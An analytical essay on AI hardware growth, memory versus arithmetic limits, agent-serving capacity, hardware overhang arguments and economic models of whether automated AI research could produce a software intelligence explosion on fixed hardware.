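These dates are consistent because each quantity applies to a different situation. Growth per chip matters when the number of chips is fixed, as it is for someone with one server. Bandwidth sets the date for decode on that server, and arithmetic sets it for reading long prompts. Epoch AI's slower estimates of growth per chip would move these dates further out, to 27 years for bandwidth and 15 for arithmetic.

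Performance per dollar is a useful measure for a buyer with a fixed budget, such as a university. Quarterly sales are useful for forecasting demand for HBM, packaging and new power connections, since factories have to supply each quarter's chips. The total stock of chips is the right quantity for estimating how much AI work the world can do, though some will be old, broken or still in a warehouse.

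Total computing capacity can grow at a different rate from the sales that add to it. Suppose sales are 1 unit in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third. Sales grow 2.5-fold each year, but total capacity goes from 1 unit to 3.5 and then 9.75, growing 3.5-fold and then 2.8-fold. If sales keep growing at the same rate, growth in capacity also slows towards 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the current growth in computing power sold as a slowdown from a surge in 2023, so the 3.3-fold growth in total capacity probably won't last. A hundredfold gain would then take closer to five years than four.

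The three-year figure for total bandwidth is the least reliable. The estimated total of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second appears to be cumulative, because it equals about 3.5 terabytes per second for each of the roughly 20 million chips shipped by late 2025. If Epoch AI counted few chips from before 2022, the total started from a small base and would have grown quickly for that reason alone.

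The difference between 3.3 and 4.1 in the last two rows probably comes from how the two series count older chips, not from memory outgrowing arithmetic. Between the A100 and the H100, arithmetic speed rose about 3.2-fold and bandwidth about 1.6-fold. Between the H100 and the GB300, 8-bit arithmetic speed and bandwidth rose by similar amounts. Totals built from these chips should therefore show arithmetic growing at least as fast as bandwidth.

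None of these trends suits a forecast of the largest training run possible at a single site, which depends on the capacity of the biggest data centre. Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) gives a seven-month doubling time for that capacity, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Planned growth is slower. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At the earlier growth rate, the largest site would have about 6 million by then.

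### An index that includes memory

Epoch AI's estimate of capacity for agents is based on its Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026. Li models how many agent requests a chip could serve at once, given its peak speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index expresses the result as a multiple of the figure for one GB300.

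Each modelled request comes with 262,000 stored tokens, so a chip needs a large, fast memory to score well. A workload of short prompts with no stored text would favour chips with fast arithmetic, which could change the ranking.

By this index, a GB300 is worth eight H200s. Its peak 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast, so comparing FLOP/s understates the newer chip's value roughly threefold. Faster memory explains only part of the difference. The GB300 has 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth, which would raise the example model's output by about the same factor. If the GB300 also used 4-bit numbers where the H200 used 8-bit ones, each byte would hold twice as many numbers, and the total gain would be 3.3-fold. The remaining factor of about 2.4 most likely comes from the fast links between chips, which connect 72 GB300s but only eight H200s. This is a rough calculation, and the index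 models the hardware in more detail.

The effect also appears in the world total. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's two Blackwell families made up about 73 per cent of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only 50 per cent of peak arithmetic. For the same peak speed, Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much capacity for agents as other chips did on average.

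Independent measurements can give very different ratios. Nvidia reports that a GB300 system served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the research firm Artificial Analysis. Nvidia chose which result to publish, and the benchmark counts only agents that get replies at a required speed. The benchmark's contexts are also much shorter, averaging about 27,000 tokens. The test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose 1.6 trillion weights would take up about 800 GB at 4 bits, or most of the memory of eight H200s. Much of the GB300's advantage may therefore come from having enough memory to hold the model and serve its users.

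Any single figure for capacity also assumes a particular reply speed. Nexithon Technologies cites two results that the industry body MLCommons published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the platform produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Total output was 61 times as high with the larger number of requests, but each user received tokens at about one-fifth the speed.

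### Whether memory is still falling behind

On 18 November, Li used the index to estimate that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90 per cent range 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Capacity therefore grew much faster than arithmetic, although it should have grown more slowly if memory is the limit for this kind of work and is falling behind.

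The result refutes the rule that memory-bound capacity must always grow more slowly than FLOP/s, but it doesn't show that memory has caught up with arithmetic on each chip. The H200 can do about 410 8-bit operations for each byte it reads and the GB300 about 625, so memory bandwidth fell further behind arithmetic on the chip that contributed most to the growth. Capacity still grew because customers bought many more chips, and because lower precision and better links let each chip do more with the bytes it reads.

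Part of the growth was also a one-off. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. Total capacity grew by a larger factor, so Epoch AI expects its growth to slow. It also estimates that moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, will raise capacity per chip only 2.2-fold. Nvidia lists the VR200's peak speed as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is 2.5 to 3.3 times the GB300's, depending on how Nvidia counts operations. With the VR200, arithmetic speed may again grow faster than capacity for agents.

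Differences in software could also make the measured growth smaller. If older chips reach only half their modelled output, as the GB300 did on Kimi K3, the growth rate is unaffected. But engineers have had longer to tune software for the H200. If the H200 reached three-quarters of its modelled output, a GB300 would be worth 5.3 H200s instead of eight.

Designers can also choose a different balance between arithmetic and memory. OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator, designed with Broadcom for inference, has less peak arithmetic than a GB300 but almost twice the bandwidth, at 15.4 trillion bytes per second. That gives it a ridge point of about 220 operations per byte at 8-bit precision. Tom's Hardware notes that 128 of these chips could in principle read a trillion-weight model more than 2,000 times per second, far more often than real inference achieves. Beyond some point, communication and other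 delays become the limit, which is one reason designers don't keep adding HBM.

Projections for the next few years depend more on the assumed growth rate than on whether capacity is measured by arithmetic or memory. At the latest rate of 4.6-fold a year, capacity for agents would grow 97-fold in three years. It would grow 36-fold at 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the capacity added by new chips is growing, and 16-fold at 2.5-fold a year. The 3.3-fold rate seems the most defensible starting point because total capacity can't keep growing faster than new sales, but the gain will be smaller if sales growth slows or the VR200 falls short of expectations.

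Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In the underlying analysis, Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of computing power was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. It expected prices for the best models to rise and everyday users to shift to smaller ones. The analysis came out before the index, so it doesn't use the 4.6-fold estimate. If it assumed lower supply, using that estimate would narrow the gap between supply and demand.

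### From wafer to finished model

Sales figures count a chip when it is sold, which can be long before it helps to produce a new model. The table gives approximate times for each step if nothing goes wrong. The last three are rough ranges based partly on individual cases.

| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Logic die made, then packaged with memory | 8 weeks |
| Packaging to shipment of the finished accelerator | 8 weeks |
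| Shipment to a working cluster | 1–6 months |
| Pre-training | 3–6 months |
| Further training, testing and release | 2–7 months |
| Total | 10–23 months |

Installation time varies most. xAI said it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but that was exceptionally quick, and chips can sit unused for much longer if the building or its power supply isn't ready. The time between pre-training and release also varies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

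A constant delay reduces the capacity available at a given date but doesn't change the growth rate. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and chips take four months to start work, only about two-thirds of the shipped capacity is running at any time. If a developer releases a model nine months after training began, the world's capacity has grown about 2.5-fold since training started. New chips can run existing models as soon as the cluster works, so new shipments increase inference capacity sooner than they improve the quality of new models.

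The hundredfold table gives shipment dates. Forecasts of running capacity should add 1 to 6 months to them, and forecasts of model releases should add 6 to 19 months. An accelerator shipped in September 2026 would therefore contribute to a model released between March 2027 and April 2028.

Memory can add time to the early stages of chip production. TrendForce said in 2024 that HBM takes more than two quarters to go from blank wafer to finished stack, so a chip designer has to secure it well before securing the logic dies. Designing a new chip takes even longer. OpenAI finished the Jalapeño design in nine months, which Tom's Hardware presents as fast, and the chip was running in OpenAI's laboratories by the Hot Chips conference.

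The memory shortage will therefore affect finished models only after a delay. If a new plant began making HBM in January 2028, production would take six months, packaging two, and getting from packaged chips to a finished model another 6 to 19, so the first models trained with its memory would appear between early 2029 and spring 2030. For the same reason, developers trained most of the models released in 2026 on chips packaged before memory prices rose most steeply.

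## How soon more hardware becomes more capable AI

More computing capacity makes AI more capable only if developers have methods that can use it. New machines add little until someone finds such methods, but if the methods already exist and machines are scarce, progress follows the supply of chips. Whether methods or machines are in short supply affects both when AI might reach a given level and how suddenly.

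### The hardware overhang argument

Researchers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec long argued that human-level AI would follow from cheap hardware. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, restate the argument as two premises: processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and someone will probably write the software within two decades after that. On this view, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

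Most critics attack the second premise, because having a fast machine doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg instead asked what would follow if hardware or software turned out to be the harder part. Sandberg (2010) explains their answer in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its developers can afford. They will have little capacity left to run more copies, so further growth will depend on new machines.

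If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough to run advanced AI. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is ready. The money that would have run one copy of the AI at the start of that period would then run about 1,000. Developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed, or a larger version. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early software breakthrough should lead to fairly gradual growth and a late one to a sudden jump.

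AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software arrives. Other writers use it differently, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests that the most useful meaning is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe an extreme version, in which copies of an AI soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Salamon (2011) also expected AI to run much faster than human speed if software was the bottleneck.

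A sudden jump of this kind depends on four premises. Hardware must keep improving while AI software stalls. Researchers must be able to discover the missing software without larger machines, and the hardware must be available when they discover it. Finally, running more copies of the AI, or faster ones, must produce much more useful work.

### The record since 2012

Hardware has improved enormously since 2012, but much of the growth in computing power happened because AI software was improving too. Spending on AI chips grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, and companies probably would not have bought so many if the software didn't work. If performance per dollar kept growing 49 per cent a year, a fixed budget would buy 54 times as much computing power after ten years. That would still be a large overhang, but far smaller than the millionfold increase from a decade of growth at OpenAI's recent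 rate.

The evidence is mixed on whether important methods can come without larger machines. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the current boom in 2012, used a kind of network that researchers had been training since the 1980s. It succeeded largely because its developers had fast GPUs and a much bigger collection of labelled images. The transformer, a later design, has an advantage over older designs that grows with computing power, so it would have looked less impressive on the machines of 2012.

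Some advances came from unused potential in existing machines, such as the improvements in chess engines since the 1990s and the move to reasoning models.

The machines would also have to be available. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, objected that developers would already have put spare hardware to work on weaker AI. That is roughly what happened, as AI chips now serve existing models and buyers compete for more. But a developer with a much better model could switch those chips to it, which is enough for an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. According to the discussion's summary of Bostrom's argument, a project could also grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. That would be difficult in late 2026 because HBM makers have already sold much of their future output.

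The premise that extra hardware produces a proportional amount of intelligence has the weakest support. Sandberg himself noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. The philosopher David Thorstad also argues that hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence, according to a summary of his paper. Neither point settles what many copies of a capable AI could do together, because no such AI existed for most of that period.

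Overall, the record fits the hardware-limited case better than the software-limited one, but Shulman and Sandberg treated the two cases as more separate than they have been. Developers needed better methods to justify buying machines, but they had to use machines to find and test those methods.

### How many copies a machine can run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy, so even if hardware limits training, the machines that trained a model can run many copies as soon as it is finished. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, expects the hardware used to train a human-level language model to be able to run millions of copies of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the hardware used to train the leading models of the time could probably run hundreds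 of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words per second.

A short calculation gives a similar answer. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and writing takes two. If the machines trained the model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, and each copy writes *s* tokens per second, then

copies = 3*D* / (*T* × *s*)

The number of weights cancels out. With 15 trillion training tokens, a 90-day run and 13 tokens (about ten words) per second, the formula gives about 445,000 copies. It leaves out attention and assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic when generating text as when training. Both simplifications can be badly wrong for long contexts.

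In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights on eight H100s, a new token takes about 402 billion operations when each user has 100,000 tokens of context (140 billion for the weights and 262 billion for attention). At peak speed, the chips could produce about 39,300 tokens per second. Memory has room for only 34 users, who each get 42.7 tokens per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, the machine could serve about 920 users at that speed (39,300 / 42.7), 27 times as many as fit in memory.

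Without batching, the error would be a factor of 127, because a single user gets only 310 tokens per second. Shorter contexts and smaller caches narrow the gap further, as the table shows at 42.7 tokens per second per user.

| Context for each user | Cache for each user (GB) | Users that memory allows | Users that arithmetic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 16.4 | 34 | 920 |
| 100,000 tokens, cache compressed tenfold | 1.6 | 340 | 920 |
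| 10,000 tokens | 1.6 | 340 | 2,220 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.16 | 3,400 | 2,590 |

At 1,000 tokens, arithmetic rather than memory limits the number of copies. At 100,000 tokens, the cache would have to shrink 27-fold before memory stopped being the limit. Software designers can achieve reductions of that size. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 1/184 as many bytes per token as the example model, though it also differs in many other ways.

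The correction also changes the larger estimate. Training the example model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 1,900 H100s, or 241 groups of eight. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, those machines have enough memory for about 8,200 copies, not 445,000. Letting each copy write more slowly wouldn't make room for more, because its cache would take up just as much memory. With 1,000-token contexts, the machines could hold over 800,000 copies, so an estimate of the number of copies means little without the context length.

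Eth and Davidson add that the first AI able to do a researcher's work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

Memory also limits how fast one copy of a model can run. At 310 tokens per second, the example model generates text about 90 times as fast as a person speaks. Speaking speed is a crude comparison for human thought, but 90 times is far below the thousandfold or millionfold speeds in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's scenario. More chips or faster memory can raise the speed, within the limits described earlier.

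### Estimates based on the brain

The overhang argument also requires an estimate of how much hardware a human-level AI would need. The human brain is the only known system with human-level intelligence, so forecasters have tried to estimate its computing capacity.

Moravec's best-known estimate, from 1998, starts with the computation image-processing programs need to imitate the retina's job. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used that figure as a lower bound and about 10¹⁷, for simulating every neuron individually, as an upper bound. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

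These figures cover only operations. Moravec also estimated that the brain stores about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly one for each synapse, the connection through which one neuron signals another. AI Impacts instead tried to measure communication in traversed edges per second, the number of links between items in a network that are followed each second. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that this measure reflects a computer's internal connections as well as its processing speed.

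AI Impacts treated neurons as the items and synapses as the links, or edges, between them. With 180 to 320 trillion synapses, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second, the brain traverses between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ edges per second.

The table converts the estimates into numbers of H100s. The communication figure assumes that each traversal takes one 32-byte memory read and that nothing else slows the machine down, so the real number would be higher. The last column shows when a single accelerator would match the brain if per-chip trends continued from the H100's release in 2022. The arithmetic and bandwidth trends come from Gholami and colleagues, and the memory capacity trend is the rise from 80 GB in 2022 to 288 GB in 2025.

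| Measure | Estimate for the brain | H100s needed | One accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ per second | 1 | 2022 |
| Operations, Bostrom's upper figure | 10¹⁷ per second | 100 | 2030 |
| Operations, Carlsmith's upper figure | 10²¹ per second | 1 million | 2047 |
| Memory capacity, Moravec | 10¹⁴ bytes | 1,250 | 2039 |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ edges per second | 170–6,100 | 2044–2059 |

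The date is 17 years later using Moravec's memory estimate than using Carlsmith's central figure, and at least 22 years later using communication. The uncertainty within a single measure matters just as much, since Carlsmith's central and upper figures differ by a factor of a million. None of the dates is a forecast of human-level AI, because an artificial system doesn't have to store or move information as the brain does.

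The dates for a single chip matter less for the largest developers. A cluster of several thousand H100s meets every estimate in the table except Carlsmith's upper figure, and Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, exceeds even that figure in arithmetic speed. If the estimates are right, these developers already have enough hardware to run something as capable as a brain.

Learning may be the harder problem. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, while the largest known training run in 2024 used about 50 times as many. Eth and Davidson expect the first AI able to automate AI research to need orders of magnitude more training computation than a brain uses while growing up. They take this as a sign that training could become much more efficient. The comparison offers some support for this, but it leaves out the evolution that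 shaped the brain's initial structure.

### Whether AI could speed up research on existing hardware

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they might find better methods without waiting for new hardware. These methods would allow more or better automated researchers, who could find further improvements. If progress keeps accelerating this way while the amount of hardware stays fixed, Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion.

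Improvements also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson measure this with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability for each doubling of all the research done so far. If the number of AI researchers grows in step with software, each doubling takes

2 raised to the power (1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At *r* = 2, each later one takes 71 per cent as long, and the model predicts unlimited progress within about three and a half months. Physical limits would stop it before then. At *r* = 0.5, the doublings take one, two, four and eight months, so software improves 16-fold in 15 months and keeps slowing down.

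To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For computer vision, their central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for other kinds of improvement, they estimated about 1 to 4 for AI software overall. But researchers made those gains while their computing power was also growing, so Eth and Davidson lowered the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. That range includes both examples above.

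They offer several reasons why a shortage of computing power for experiments might not stop progress. More efficient training reduces the computation each experiment needs, and AI researchers could design experiments better and stop failing ones early. The researchers could also test ideas on small models, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. Work on prompts and on the software around a model needs few large experiments.

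Gundlach and colleagues found gains that depend on scale, which weakens the case for small experiments. But developers may have found methods with such gains because their budgets were growing, and they might look for different methods if hardware stopped improving.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which describes how easily one can replace the other. More of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcer input limits the result if it is below 1. Suppose both inputs matter equally and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing power. Its research effort rises 30-fold at an elasticity of 2, but only doubles at 0.5, and in that case even unlimited researchers couldn't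 raise it further.

One study compared wages, computing prices, staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, the study estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

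A second version counted experiments close to the size of the largest AI models, which became more expensive as those models grew. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers would not help without more experiments.

The data aren't enough to choose between the two versions. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's computing power for research was always a third of what it used for training. The second version is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio means the number of large experiments never changes. Later evidence casts doubt on the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to final training runs,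 with the rest going to experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid estimating the elasticity and ask how much better models improve research overall. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A one-point gain in the index leads to lasting acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

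Models gain 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. For each point to lead to at least one more, it must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. That increase eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds about one more point.

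For comparison, they used the fourfold productivity gain from AI that Anthropic's staff reported, though they consider it an overestimate. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain comes to 9 per cent per point. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small-scale training, the threshold rises to 42 per cent. Two of the researchers write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule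 out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point is probably also rising as models can do more of the work.

More AI researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. METR found a related limit when it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour had cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The agents found some cheap improvements at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars.

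That result comes from one task, with a program people had already improved many times, but it suggests that running more copies of an AI isn't a reliable substitute for running a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this distinction by assuming that research needs many complementary tasks. Cheaper AI adds effort to the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only humans can do. The model leaves out limits on training and experiments by design, so it can't show whether those limits would stop an acceleration.

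In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, instead considers whether software alone could produce gains of more than 500-fold above the existing trend.

### What a memory limit adds

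Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that the amount of AI research labour is proportional to the level of software. If memory limits how many copies of an AI researcher can run, this assumption holds only when better software also reduces memory use. A method that halves the operations per token but moves as many bytes reduces the compute needed for training without allowing more AI researchers to run.

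Eth and Davidson's model can be changed so that each doubling of software multiplies the number of AI researchers by 2 raised to the power *m*, instead of by 2. Progress then accelerates only if *r* × *m* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.4, acceleration would continue at *m* = 1 but die out at *m* = 0.5.

Memory savings could also make *m* greater than 1. DeepSeek cut its cache per token 437-fold in less than three years, while algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year would have improved at most 27-fold in that time. AI researchers could work on such savings themselves. Cunningham and colleagues model cheaper inference as a second feedback loop, which could start an acceleration even if better training methods weren't enough. They judge this loop to be weak at present because agents' returns fall quickly as spending rises. A memory limit therefore reduces the number of AI researchers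 at first but may not prevent a later acceleration.

Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

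Agents and training experiments also compete for memory, which a count of FLOP/s doesn't measure. Thirty-four agents with long contexts would leave about 96 per cent of the example machine's arithmetic capacity idle, but a training experiment couldn't use that capacity, because the agents' caches fill the memory. A developer would do better to run the agents on chips with less arithmetic capacity and plenty of memory, such as the H20, and keep the faster chips for experiments.

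An agent needn't use much memory while it waits for results. With a 100,000-token context, it occupies about 1/34 of the machine, and rebuilding its cache takes the whole machine about 1.7 seconds. If it has to wait longer than about a minute for an experiment, discarding the cache and rebuilding it later takes less machine time than keeping it. This works less well for agents that stop every few seconds to run a short program, whose caches tie up memory during each stop unless the operator can move them quickly to cheaper memory.

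Memory can also limit reinforcement learning experiments with long attempts. A thousand AI researchers could plan such experiments better, but they couldn't make one attempt finish sooner without a faster way to generate its tokens. New HBM plants take years to build, so an acceleration lasting only months would have to rely on the memory already in data centres, the chips already on order and any efficiency gains the researchers could find in software.
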